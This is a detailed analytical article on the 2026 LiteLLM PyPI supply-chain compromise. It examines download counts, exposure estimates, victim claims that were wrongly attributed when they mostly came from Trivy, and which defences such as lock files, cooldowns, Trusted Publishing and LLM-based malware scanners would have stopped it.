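PyPI's system quarantined Telnyx automatically after reports from researchers whom PyPI trusts, yet the step from first report to quarantine took 45 minutes longer than it did for LiteLLM. The time of day probably contributed, since the attackers uploaded the first Telnyx version at 03:51 UTC, before dawn in Europe and close to midnight on the east coast of the United States. Automatic quarantine removes the wait for an administrator, but somebody still has to examine the package and report it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3*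 (2026) credits one person from Google's open-source security team and one from Endor Labs with reporting Telnyx.

Sources also disagree about how long the Telnyx packages were available, and this time the package's owner gives the longer figure. Telnyx (2026) says PyPI had quarantined both versions by 10:13 UTC, and the advisory text in Wiz's *GHSA-955r-262c-33jc* (2026) uses that time to calculate an exposure of 6 hours 22 minutes. PyPI's interval would end at 07:33. Because Telnyx says "by" 10:13, PyPI may have blocked the versions earlier and Telnyx staff may have noticed only then. PyPI carried out the quarantine and should know when it happened, but there is no public record of an outside download, like McMahon's, to check its figure against.

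The first 16 minutes of the Telnyx window were harmless because the malware in version 4.87.1 failed to run. The attackers had typed `Setup()` where the code needed `setup()`. They fixed the error in 4.87.2, which they uploaded at 04:07.

### What the two download counts measure

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in PyPI's public log, 14,532 of 1.82.7 and 32,464 of 1.82.8, but the count was cut off at the wrong time. PyPI's count is much larger because it covers the whole window. PyPI doesn't divide its total by version, but 1.82.8 was the newest release for all but the first 13 minutes, so most of the extra downloads were probably of that more dangerous version.

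The download rates differ as well:

- FutureSearch: 46,996 downloads ÷ 46 minutes ≈ 1,020 a minute
- PyPI: 119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute

If both counts are correct, there were about 72,000 downloads in the remaining 106 minutes, or 680 a minute. Downloads may have slowed because warnings had begun to spread by 11:48 and because machines that already had a copy no longer needed to fetch one. The two teams may also have filtered the log differently.

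PyPI used the download rate to estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installs were unpinned. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or around 1,700 a minute. During the attack, installers fetched the malicious versions about 780 times a minute, 46 per cent of the normal rate. If the quarantine came at 13:24, spreading the same downloads over the 165 minutes from the first upload gives a slightly lower rate of 720 a minute, or 42 per cent.

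The estimate is more sensitive to the normal rate. Snyk's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 2,360 a minute, would reduce the unpinned share to a third. Comparing FutureSearch's faster early rate with PyPI's 1,700 a minute would raise it to 60 per cent. A weekly average is also only a rough guide to a few hours on one Tuesday, when Europe was at work but most Americans had not yet started. PyPI would get a firmer answer by calculating what fraction of downloads of all LiteLLM versions during the same 152 minutes were malicious.

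### Why a download is not a victim

PyPI's log records the time of each download, the version of the file and the program that fetched it, but not the person or company that downloaded it. The Python Packaging User Guide calls download counts "highly inaccurate" and lists reasons they can be too high or too low.

Caches lower the download count. Pip keeps a copy of what it downloads, so an ordinary user who installs the same version several times normally counts once, as lesteve points out in *PyPI in the face*. A developer who installed 1.82.8 in three separate environments on one laptop may appear in the log as a single download.

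Build pipelines raise the download count because many download every package again on each run. Pipelines that the fork bomb crashed may have retried automatically, adding more downloads. The statistics site PyPI Stats can filter out downloads by some automated tools, but according to the site, most pipelines install packages with ordinary pip or uv, so their downloads look the same as people's.

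Mirrors, servers that keep copies of PyPI's packages, can make the download count overstate or understate the attack's reach. For example, one company's pipeline might install LiteLLM on 200 clean machines during the attack, while another company's mirror fetches the file once and passes it on to 200 laptops. PyPI would log 200 downloads for the first company, which may have only one set of secrets to replace, and one download for the second, which could have 200 sets.

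Mirrors that copy every package explain very little of the LiteLLM download count. A commenter in *liteLLM compromised?*, the thread on Python's discussion forum, complained that news reports routinely count malware downloads as victims when many come from such mirrors, which is a serious objection for an obscure package with 600 downloads. But in FutureSearch's data, pip made 23,142 of the 1.82.8 downloads and uv made 8,901, leaving 421 for everything else. Dedicated mirroring programs such as bandersnatch appear in the log under their own names, so they can account for little more than one per cent of the total. According to the site PyPI Stats, mirrors are likely to hide downloads of popular packages more than they inflate them.

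Some downloads came from people investigating the attack, such as the copy in McMahon's container, which never ran the code.

FutureSearch treats the 23,142 pip downloads as 23,142 environments in which the malware ran. Retries and repeated builds make that number unreliable, and pip does not execute the .pth file while installing it. The code in version 1.82.7, which made up 31 per cent of FutureSearch's count, ran only if something loaded LiteLLM's proxy. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to record separately where the package was present and where it probably ran, which nobody can do from PyPI's log.

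### The packages that depended on LiteLLM

FutureSearch also studied how LiteLLM could have reached people as a transitive dependency. It found 2,337 packages in the PyPI data that listed LiteLLM as a requirement. For each one, it read the LiteLLM version rule in the release that was newest at 11:25 UTC on 24 March. The timing matters because many maintainers excluded the malicious versions soon afterwards. The mistake about the quarantine does not affect this analysis, since 11:25 was still during the attack and before the first public warning.

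FutureSearch sorted the rules into five categories:

| Rule | Example | Packages | Malicious versions allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | `litellm` | 283 (12%) | Yes |
| Minimum version only | `litellm>=1.80` | 1,388 (59%) | Yes |
| Upper limit above 1.82 | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 383 (16%) | Yes |
| Upper limit below 1.82 | `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | 74 (3%) | No |
| One exact safe version | `litellm==1.80.0` | 209 (9%) | No |

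In total, 2,054 packages, or 88 per cent, allowed the malicious versions. Of these, 383 had an upper limit, but it was too high to exclude them. Developers set limits such as `<2.0` to avoid a major redesign that might break their programs, and these limits still allow a malicious release numbered 1.82.8.

FutureSearch says these packages "would have resolved to a compromised version", which is a little too strong, because a rule that allows 1.82.8 does not guarantee that 1.82.8 will be installed. Another package in the same environment might have required an older LiteLLM, and a lock file made before the attack would have kept the version it recorded. Only installs or updates during the window could have fetched a compromised version.

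FutureSearch's figure of 88 per cent is based on the version rules that package authors wrote, while PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installs were unpinned is based on what installers fetched. The two are compatible because many users of packages with loose rules had pinned the LiteLLM version themselves. In FutureSearch's data, uv accounted for a larger share of downloads of the safe versions than of the malicious ones, which FutureSearch attributes to lock files.

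The study gives every package equal weight, so an abandoned experiment counts as much as a toolkit with millions of users. The 2,337 packages also exclude any application that does not list LiteLLM itself but requires a package that does, even though installing that application that morning could have brought in the malware.

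## Who was exposed and who was harmed

PyPI's log does not name anyone who downloaded the malicious packages. Evidence about victims comes from companies' own statements and, since August 2026, from a large archive of stolen files that several security companies have examined. News reports often call an organisation "affected" without saying how far the attack got there. That word can cover four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

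| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The malicious package was on the organisation's machines | An installation log or a leftover copy of the package |
| It ran | Traces of its processes, or the backdoor file it created |
| Attackers took secrets | A record of the upload, or the organisation's secrets among the attackers' files |
| Somebody used the secrets | A stranger's login with a key that was on an infected machine |

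The official advisory, which Schaumann forwarded to a security mailing list, tells anyone who installed and ran the package to treat their credentials as exposed. That is sound advice, but the fact that a company followed it does not prove that the company lost anything. Nobody knows whether even the upload from the FutureSearch engineer's laptop succeeded.

### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the company is valued at $10 billion and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. At the end of March, Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, called Mercor the first to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign.

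Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Fortune that the company was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Her statement supports the claim that the malicious package reached Mercor, but it is not evidence of thousands of victims, because Mercor could not know how many other companies the attack had reached. The malware probably ran at Mercor too, since Hagberg also told The Record that the company had moved to contain the incident and was investigating it with outside forensics experts.

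The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data and posted samples of it. The Record reported that the group claimed hundreds of gigabytes, while SANS reported a claim of about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. According to Data Phoenix, Hagberg would not say what data the intruders had accessed or whether the Lapsus$ claims were related to LiteLLM.

The LiteLLM malware collected passwords, keys and settings files, which take up little space, and was not built to copy terabytes of source code. If the larger figure is right, somebody probably entered Mercor's systems separately and copied the data, perhaps using credentials stolen by the malware. Arghire, writing for SecurityWeek, mentions a reported partnership in which Lapsus$ would help TeamPCP make money from stolen data and access. That makes it plausible that Lapsus$ used the stolen credentials, but it could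 have had another way in, and Mercor had not confirmed the group's claims when Arghire wrote in early April.

Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its AI incident database. The summary also presents the exposure of customers' data as fact. Fortune, which spoke to Mercor, described reports about customers' datasets and secret AI projects as unconfirmed. Mercor lost business because of Meta's decision, regardless of what the attackers took, but the decision does not establish that Meta's data was stolen.

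### Victims of the wider campaign

The strongest public evidence that someone used stolen secrets concerns the European Commission, which the attackers reached through Trivy. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had "high confidence" that the Trivy compromise led to a break-in to one of the Commission's AWS accounts. The intruders took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. SOCRadar cites the case in an article about LiteLLM to show the campaign's reach, so readers could mistake the Commission for a LiteLLM victim.

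Ransomware victims are harder to trace to LiteLLM. Sophos, another security company, confirmed at least one attack in which criminals deployed the Vect ransomware using credentials from TeamPCP, but not which compromised package the credentials came from. Vect's website for publishing stolen data attributes some victims to the LiteLLM and Trivy campaign, but these labels are the criminals' own and combine the two attacks.

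SANS had already covered an investigation at the data company Databricks and a release of data from the drug maker AstraZeneca when it named Mercor as the first organisation to make an official disclosure. This evidence does not confirm Databricks or AstraZeneca as a victim of the LiteLLM attack.

### What CloudSEK counted

On 11 August 2026, CloudSEK announced that it had identified more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines potentially exposed in the attack. It would not name the "intelligence sources" that supplied the data. In The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack* (2026), CloudSEK says the data consists of files and logs captured by the attackers, which it judged to belong to the campaign. CloudSEK did not collect anything from the organisations it named.

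Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, independently obtained what appears to be the same material. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* presents Hudson Rock's analysis of a 153-gigabyte compressed archive containing 433,909 files. The figure of 434,000 therefore almost certainly counts files, not pipelines as CloudSEK said. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* and ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* both repeated CloudSEK's error.

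Hudson Rock tied 118,829 of the files to 2,488 company domains, an average of about 48 files per domain. Each of these files is a dump, a copy of the settings and secrets that the malware found on a build machine during one run. A pipeline that ran 20 times with a malicious tool could have produced 20 dumps, so the files probably came from far fewer than 118,829 separate pipelines.

The differences between counts of organisations are less troubling. SOCRadar worked from 2,188 organisation records, which probably explains the 2,100 in The Hacker News' headline, although the article gives CloudSEK's figure of 2,500. SOCRadar attributes the gap to differences in which records identify an owner. Hudson Rock counted domains, and one company can own several. Many other files contain working passwords but no company name, email address or server name, so none of these totals include their owners.

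Hudson Rock and CloudSEK seem to have examined the same files, so their agreement about where the archive came from is not independent confirmation. Hudson Rock's screenshots are better evidence, because they show AWS keys in plain text. If the files came from the malware's encrypted uploads, somebody with the attackers' private key must have decrypted them first.

### Trivy, not LiteLLM, accounts for most of it

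CloudSEK blamed LiteLLM in its opening summary, but further down it described the dataset as covering malicious builds of Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM. Hudson Rock attributed the dumps to machines that had run the malicious LiteLLM package. SOCRadar tested the attribution to LiteLLM by checking the dates in the records.

The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March and the latest from 20:09 on 24 March. Of the 2,188 organisations, 2,085 (95 per cent) had lost data before 24 March, the day the attackers uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions, so their first loss could not have come through LiteLLM. SOCRadar links the first record to Trivy 0.69.4, but that version only became available for download at 18:22, according to GitHub's advisory. The first victim more likely ran trivy-action, which had been malicious since 17:43.

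That leaves 103 organisations that first appear on 24 March. Some of them may have lost data before the first malicious LiteLLM version went online at 10:39 that morning, or through a copy of Trivy that was still in use. But an organisation that lost secrets through Trivy on 19 March could have lost more through LiteLLM five days later, so 103 is not an upper limit on LiteLLM's victims in the dataset. SOCRadar could get closer to an upper limit by counting organisations with any record after 10:39 on 24 March.

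The kinds of secrets in the records also fit a compromise of a widely used security scanner better than one of an AI library. SOCRadar found AWS keys for 321 organisations but OpenAI keys for only 157, about 7 per cent of the total.

The dataset may miss many of the people LiteLLM reached. Hudson Rock matched files to companies using details that build systems record, such as the name of the company's code server. A developer's laptop or a server running the LiteLLM proxy often lacks these details, so secrets stolen from it are more likely to be among the unidentified files.

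SecurityWeek corrected the story on 14 August under the headline "Trivy, Not LiteLLM Behind the 2,500 Org Compromise". CloudSEK's position had also changed by September. Its *Did the LiteLLM Breach Affect Indian Companies?* (2026) examined seven Indian organisations from CloudSEK's data and declined to call any of them a confirmed LiteLLM victim. Six had records only from 19 and 20 March. The seventh had a record from 24 March, but CloudSEK said this did not establish that the organisation had installed the malicious package.

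### How a file becomes a company's name

CloudSEK and Hudson Rock had to infer each file's owner from its contents. The most useful clues are the address of the build server and the email address of the programmer whose change started the job, but these can point to different companies. In one case from Hudson Rock, the programmer had an email address at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server addresses belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Hudson Rock concluded that the file came from AdsWizz. A match based only on email could even name an unrelated company if, say, an employee used a work address while contributing to somebody else's open-source project.

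CloudSEK grades each match by how confident it is that the file belongs to the organisation. SOCRadar counted 56 per cent of the records as high confidence, 39 per cent as medium and 6 per cent as low. The grade does not measure how badly the attack hurt the organisation. Volkswagen, for example, is a high-confidence match with 2,242 recorded pipeline runs but no recorded secrets.

High secret counts can also mislead. SOCRadar found one organisation with 3,459 secrets in six files, possibly because a few jobs printed very long lists of settings. Counts for the same company also vary between sources. CloudSEK lists 10 secrets and 19 runs for Samsung, while Hudson Rock describes 17 dumps containing hundreds of sensitive items.

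CloudSEK says that its figures "should not be read as proof" that every listed organisation was compromised. It recommends calling them "potentially exposed" pending further verification. SecurityWeek and ITPro both repeated this caveat when they named companies such as Nvidia, Samsung and Cisco, but neither article includes a response from any of those companies.

If a file in the dataset is genuine and contains a company's password, malware ran somewhere and the attackers took that password. CloudSEK's September analysis is therefore too cautious when it treats a company's presence in the dataset as only a link to the incident, and not as proof that malware ran or collected anything. It remains uncertain whether CloudSEK has the right company, which malicious tool stole the file and whether anybody used its contents.

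### How common LiteLLM is

Wiz estimated that about 36 per cent of cloud environments contain LiteLLM, and Legit Security's *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon* gives the same figure. Wiz sells software that inspects companies' cloud accounts, so the estimate is presumably based on its customers, who may not be typical.

Even if the 36 per cent figure holds for every company, it measures only how popular LiteLLM is. A company with one old, pinned copy is counted, although it was in no danger on 24 March. The estimate is also a poor guide to laptops, which are not part of a company's cloud account.

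In *33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments and the C2 Servers Behind TeamPCP's Supply Chain*, the security company Hunt.io reports finding about 33,000 deployments by searching its internet scans for a page that LiteLLM servers display. "Exposed" here means that outsiders can reach the server over the internet, not that the server ran the malware.

### What the criminals say they have

SOCRadar found a broker on Telegram offering a bundle of more than 150 gigabytes of compressed data from LiteLLM, Trivy and CanisterWorm, the group's npm worm. Hudson Rock's archive is almost the same size, which SOCRadar takes as a sign that the seller has the whole collection. That is reasonable, though a fraudster could have copied the size from published reports. The advertisement does not specify how much of the data came from LiteLLM.

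eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) compares Hudson Rock's 153 gigabytes with a report by Mocchis that puts the stolen material at 195 terabytes, over 1,200 times as much. The two figures may cover different material. Hudson Rock's archive consists mostly of small text files from build machines. A collection of 195 terabytes would have to include much more, such as code and databases that intruders copied after logging in with stolen credentials. A collection on that scale is conceivable, since Australian police took about 100 terabytes from one address in August, but eSecurity Planet does not explain how Mocchis arrived at its figure.

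Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* attributes an estimated 500,000 stolen credentials to the LiteLLM attack. The police gave a similar number, over half a million, for all of the syndicate's alleged thefts. If both figures describe the same haul, the LiteLLM attack accounts for only part of it.

### Why stolen secrets stay useful

An API key works for anyone who has a copy. The service that receives it checks whether the key is valid and what it permits, but usually cannot detect that it was stolen. Deleting LiteLLM from the infected machine does not disable a stolen key, which keeps working until it expires or its owner cancels it.

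Some of the stolen secrets expired almost at once. SOCRadar found GitHub Actions tokens for 131 organisations, and GitHub cancels the standard kind when the job that uses it ends. The most common category in the dataset was login tokens of various kinds, which affected 1,001 organisations. Many of these tokens probably lasted only minutes or hours. Ordinary AWS access keys and the private keys used to log in to remote computers normally have no expiry date, so a company that overlooked one in March could still have been vulnerable when CloudSEK published its list in August.

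The FBI warned in July that criminals connected to the group would probably use the stolen credentials long after the thefts. Criminals also resell credentials, and in April Vect gave members of the criminal forum BreachForums access to its ransomware, so the person who uses a stolen key may have had no part in the theft.

CloudSEK told ITPro that activity through valid credentials "can be much harder for security teams to detect". Even a company that notices a suspicious login may be unable to tell where the thief got the key. Suppose a build pipeline held one AWS key, ran the malicious Trivy on 19 March and installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 on 24 March. In June, somebody uses the key from a rented server. AWS's log can show which key was used, when, and from what internet address, but not which of the two programs stole it. The key might also have leaked months earlier in some unrelated way.

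*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that after LiteLLM's second compromise in October, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious package. A company that sees a new key misused that soon after an infection has a strong reason to suspect the package. If the misuse came three months later, linking it to the package would require a key that existed only on the machine running LiteLLM and a record showing that no other malicious tool had run there.

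## Which defences would have stopped the March attack

Users and LiteLLM's publisher both had defences available on 24 March. A lock file or a one-day cooldown would have kept the malicious LiteLLM packages off a user's machine. If the publisher had run its security scans in a separate environment, the attackers probably would not have obtained the publishing token.

| Defence | Who has to act | Effect on the March packages |
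|---|---|---|
| Hash check alone | User | None |
| Exact version, or a lock file made earlier | User | Blocks both |
| Cooldown of a day or more | User | Blocks both, if somebody reports them in time |
| Trusted Publishing, with old tokens cancelled | Publisher | Blocks the uploads the attackers made |
| Signed attestations | Publisher and user | Block both only if the installer insists on one |
| Isolated scanning stage | Publisher | Prevents the theft, if the scanner was the thief |
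| Malware scanning | PyPI or user | Catches 1.82.8 easily, 1.82.7 less easily |
| Limits on .pth files | Python's developers | Affect only 1.82.8 |

### Hash checks, pinned versions and lock files

The malicious files passed pip's hash check because the attackers had uploaded them with a valid token, so PyPI listed their hashes as genuine. A stricter mode, `pip install --require-hashes`, checks files against hashes the user supplies, so with a list made on 23 March it would have accepted only an older release. Snyk says this mode would have accepted the malicious files too, but that is true only for a user who had already recorded a malicious file's hash.

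Pinning protects a project if the pinned file was chosen before the attack, and lock files work the same way. Aider, an AI programming tool, pinned its version of LiteLLM, and Snyk lists Aider as safe. LiteLLM also credits pinning for the safety of its official Docker image, but this is weaker evidence. LiteLLM says the image did not rely on the compromised PyPI packages, so it might have been safe without pinning.

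Pinning is free, but a pinned program also misses security fixes. Snyk's advice on 24 March to stay on 1.82.6 or earlier was right that day, but the proxy in 1.82.6 had three serious flaws that LiteLLM fixed in 1.83.0. A fourth flaw, in the code that checks API keys, let attackers send their own commands to the database, and LiteLLM didn't fix it until 1.83.7. A company that pinned its proxy to 1.82.6 in March and never updated it was safe from the malware but exposed to all four flaws.

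### Cooldowns

A lock file gives no protection at the moment somebody updates it, but a cooldown does. With this line in its global settings file, uv ignores any version less than three days old:

```
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

At 11:00 UTC on 24 March, uv would have skipped 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which were minutes old. It would also have skipped the clean 1.82.6, which was two days old, and installed an earlier release.

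PyPI recommends a global cooldown setting because a cooldown set in one project does not cover anything installed outside it. A project-level cooldown would not have covered the editor plug-in that infected Callum McMahon's laptop. In his April 2026 essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, the programmer Cal Paterson similarly points out that a single `pip install litellm` run outside the project would bypass the cooldown.

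Few people could have set this up easily in March. According to a list that Willison published on the day of the attack, uv had accepted settings like "three days" since December 2025. Pip accepted only a fixed date, so its users needed a script to move the date forward every day. Pip 26.1 made the script unnecessary in April. In July, GitHub gave Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates, a three-day cooldown by default. This delays Dependabot's proposals but doesn't affect a programmer who runs pip directly.

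The best-known evidence for cooldowns is a survey of ten prominent attacks that the security engineer William Woodruff published in November 2025. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports his finding that attackers usually had less than a week before they were detected. Woodruff estimated that a one-week cooldown would cut users' exposure by 80 to 90 per cent. He could include only attacks that had been discovered, so the true figure may be lower. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) examines which popular projects turned the setting on, and leaves whether it works to later research.

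A twelve-hour cooldown on new releases, which Datadog calls an "aggressive lower bound", would have stopped the LiteLLM attack, because PyPI blocked the packages within about two and a half hours.

### Delayed security fixes

A cooldown delays fixes as well as malware. LiteLLM released version 1.83.0, which included fixes for the proxy, on 30 March. A three-day cooldown would have prevented users from installing it until 2 April.

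Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how much such a delay matters. One argued that users need to upgrade at once because language models can now read a fix, identify the flaw and write an attack quickly. Others replied that most reported flaws are irrelevant to any given system, or that attackers take days to reach most of the affected machines. LiteLLM has since sided with the first view, saying that AI agents can turn a public fix into instructions for an attack. It announced a private registry that will give organisations the most urgent fixes before they are made public.

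A cooldown can delay security fixes, but exceptions solve much of this problem. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates by default, and a pip or uv user can override it for a single installation. The user still has to know that a fix exists, so PyPI recommends combining a cooldown with a scanner that reports known vulnerabilities.

An attacker could try to pass off malware as a security fix, but that would be harder than just stealing a token because it would also require a published security notice, and such notices attract attention.

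### What happens if everyone waits

If every LiteLLM user had set a three-day cooldown, no laptop would have run out of memory on the morning of 24 March, and McMahon would have had nothing to investigate. The malicious packages might then have stayed on PyPI until the third day and infected everyone at once. Paterson also objects to cooldowns on moral grounds, arguing that people who set them use everyone else as unpaid testers.

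Woodruff answers that security companies and researchers inspect new releases without waiting for a victim, and have a financial reason to be quick. He repeated this in a discussion of Paterson's essay on the site Lobsters, naming Trivy and LiteLLM as attacks that scanning companies had detected. He also thinks some people will always install new versions immediately, whatever anyone recommends.

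LiteLLM is an awkward example for him, because PyPI apparently acted on users' reports and not on the OpenSSF scanner's earlier finding.

Woodruff's argument is stronger if we consider what would have happened without McMahon. The public malware database was slow to import the scanner's finding, but it did so on the morning of 26 March, about a day before a three-day cooldown would have let 1.82.8 through, so somebody would have had time to act on it. The Telnyx attack supports Woodruff more directly, because reports from trusted researchers triggered PyPI's block within four hours.

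He has less evidence for 1.82.7, because no public scanner result covers it. Datadog warns that as cooldowns spread, attackers may write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period has passed. The malware in 1.82.7 already stayed inactive until somebody loaded the proxy.

Paterson would rather have PyPI hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. The Linux distribution Debian similarly waits two to ten days before a package enters its testing version. An upload queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns and give scanners time to check each release. PyPI could also notify a project's maintainers that a release was waiting. LiteLLM's staff had not made 1.82.7, so a notification might have let them stop the attack before it reached any users.

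Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from programmers who are used to it. PyPI would also have to decide which security fixes could skip the queue. PyPI had announced no plans for a queue when Brockmeier wrote in April.

### Stopping the upload

Trusted Publishing would have prevented the uploads the attackers made, because LiteLLM would have had no permanent token for the scanner to steal.

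LiteLLM could not have used Trusted Publishing with its existing release process. It released its packages from CircleCI, and PyPI lists only GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState as supported platforms. LiteLLM would first have had to move its releases to one of these, as it later did with GitHub Actions, and it would also have had to cancel its old tokens.

The attackers might then have tried to publish through the pipeline. They controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive and may have been able to use it to change the release instructions or start a release. PyPI suggests requiring a person to approve each release, but this helps only if the attackers do not control the approver's account. Going through the pipeline would at least have taken them longer and left more traces on GitHub.

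A signed attestation, published alongside a package, records which pipeline produced the file. The signature covers the file's hash, so the attestation is valid only for that file. If LiteLLM had published attestations with all its earlier releases, their absence from 1.82.7 would have been a warning sign. But an installer would have rejected the package only if the user had configured it to require one.

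An attestation records where a package came from, so malware released through a project's own pipeline can still have a valid one. In October, LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published a malicious release.

Isolating the pipeline stages would have worked earlier, by preventing the theft of the publishing token. If the security scan had run on a machine without release secrets, a malicious Trivy could not have taken the token. The isolation would have had to cover the GitHub tokens too, because a stolen one might have let the attackers alter the release stage. All this assumes that LiteLLM's account of the theft is right. Boost Security raised the possibility that the token leaked from a developer's computer, in which case isolating the stages would have made no difference.

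### Scanning for malware

Snyk suggests that an installer could check every package for .pth files that contain terms such as `subprocess`, `base64` or `exec`. No widely used pip plug-in did this in March, and the check would have missed 1.82.7.

A scanner for all of PyPI has to examine far more than .pth files without raising more false alarms than its staff can handle. Language models might help, because they can analyse the purpose of code as well as the commands it contains. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) divides this work among AI agents. One plans the investigation, a second decodes hidden code and a third looks up suspicious web addresses. In a test on 500 malicious and 2,500 safe packages, the agents caught 98.4 per cent of the malware on the first attempt and wrongly flagged two safe packages. Analysis of the remaining malicious packages had reached a 20-minute time limit, and the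 agents identified all of them when Toda and Mori ran the analysis again.

GuardDog, a scanner that uses fixed rules, caught 85 per cent of the same malware and wrongly flagged 206 safe packages. At that rate, it would produce about 60 false alarms a day if it checked the 700 to 800 new projects that appear on PyPI daily, while CHASE would produce fewer than one.

The version of CHASE that its creators tested would still have missed both LiteLLM packages. To save time, it reads only a package's installation script, its main `__init__.py` file and the files that `__init__.py` loads, so it would not have read the .pth file or the proxy module. Toda and Mori acknowledge that about 12 per cent of known malicious packages hide their code outside the places CHASE checks.

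In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models directly whether code was malicious and got much less consistent results. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of malware it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The models missed little, but in 51 per cent of the set-ups, most of the packages they flagged were safe. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. The average score was 0.74 when the question contained no examples and 0.23 when it included a few.

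These scores come from a small, easy test. The researchers collected 4,070 packages, but this test used one file from each of 103 packages, only ten of which were malicious. None of the safe packages had more than 260 lines of code, whereas LiteLLM's attackers hid 12 lines in a large, established package. On the other hand, the best model in the test was GPT-4.1, which is far weaker than those available by late 2026. Ryan and colleagues mention the LiteLLM attack only as an example.

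Another difficulty is that a model may recognise famous malware from its training data. *MalTotal* (2026) tests for this on 260 malicious packages released after January 2025. Its detector still performed well on packages newer than its model's training data, although the paper acknowledges that familiarity may have helped slightly. Cost also matters if PyPI is to check every upload. *MOLOT System Card* (2026) describes using large models to label examples, then training a smaller, cheaper model to scan packages.

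### The experiment that tested LiteLLM

Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, did run one of the March packages. Their system checks whether a new version of a package behaves differently in a particular program:

1. It finds which of the package's functions the program uses.
2. A language model writes a short test that calls those functions.
3. The system runs the test in a sealed container, once with the old version and once with the new one.
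4. It records network connections, files written, programs started and secrets read.
5. It subtracts the old version's behaviour from the new version's and judges what is left.

Preflight compared LiteLLM 1.82.6 with 1.82.7 in two test programs. In the first, which started the proxy, 1.82.7 tried to contact two cloud metadata addresses and ran 12 programs that 1.82.6 had not, and Preflight classified it as malicious. The second only sent requests to a model, and there Preflight found no suspicious change and classified 1.82.7 as clean. In a separate test, it also classified all 100 safe packages as clean.

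The "clean" verdict was correct for the program that only sent requests, since the malicious code never ran there. But it would be dangerous for a company that later started the proxy from the same installation. The successful test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers added the proxy program as an exploratory case when they already knew where the malware was. They did not test version 1.82.8, whose .pth file should have revealed the malware even in the program that only sent requests.

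The language model only wrote the tests, which cost about three cents in total for all the attacks studied. The researchers also asked a larger model for verdicts, but every request was too long, so the verdicts came from fixed rules. Preflight only checks a program if its dependencies are pinned to exact versions. The users most at risk in March installed whatever version was newest. They would have had to pin LiteLLM before using Preflight, and pinning an older version would have protected them anyway.

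### Restricting .pth files

A week after the attack, *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed that lines of code in `.pth` files should stop working after three years. A package that needs to run code at startup would instead include a separate `.start` file that names a function elsewhere in the package.

The Steering Council, which decides on changes to Python, accepted the proposal. In its announcement in the *PEP 829* discussion, it asked Warsaw to state plainly that a malicious package could still run code at startup. Attackers could put the same malware in an ordinary module and name it in a `.start` file. The proposal still helps because anyone listing a package's files could see that it runs code when Python starts, and could read the function instead of a block of encoded text.

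Python 3.15 includes the new system, but the attackers' file would still work there because the three-year period has only begun. The change also caused certain older .pth files to produce an error every time Python started. Warsaw helped fix this in *gh-156404*.

*Idea*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, includes a stricter proposal that installers ask for permission before adding any file that runs at startup. This would have been an obstacle to 1.82.8, since LiteLLM's users had no reason to expect such a file. The thread also discusses having PyPI reject most packages that contain .pth files. PyPI would need to make exceptions for legitimate tools, and one participant objected that users would then depend on it always choosing them correctly. Neither measure would have affected 1.82.7.

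### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM stopped publishing for about a week before it released 1.83.0. By then, according to Dholakia and Jaff, the company had replaced or deleted every secret the attackers might have reached, including those for PyPI, GitHub and Docker. It had also deleted about 6,000 old branches of its code and pinned the GitHub Actions steps it used. It was still pinning the tools on CircleCI and planned a cooldown for the software its pipeline depends on.

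The new pipeline addressed the weaknesses that had let the attackers in. Besides Trusted Publishing and the separate repositories, Dholakia describes isolated environments for security scans and unit tests. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images with Cosign so that users could check who had made them. Signed images would not have helped in March because the attackers uploaded only to PyPI. LiteLLM still planned to add a signed record of how each release was built from its source.

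LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* release notes describe the pipeline as rebuilt "from scratch". In an April update, LiteLLM wrote that the changes were in use but also that it had "begun moving" to isolated environments, so some of the work probably came after v1.83.0.

Besides Mandiant, LiteLLM brought in Veria Labs, a group of security testers, to examine the proxy and the new pipeline. LiteLLM also compared earlier releases with their source code and found no tampering. It says on its incident page that the comparison covered every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 on both PyPI and Docker, but the list of PyPI releases starts at 1.81.3.

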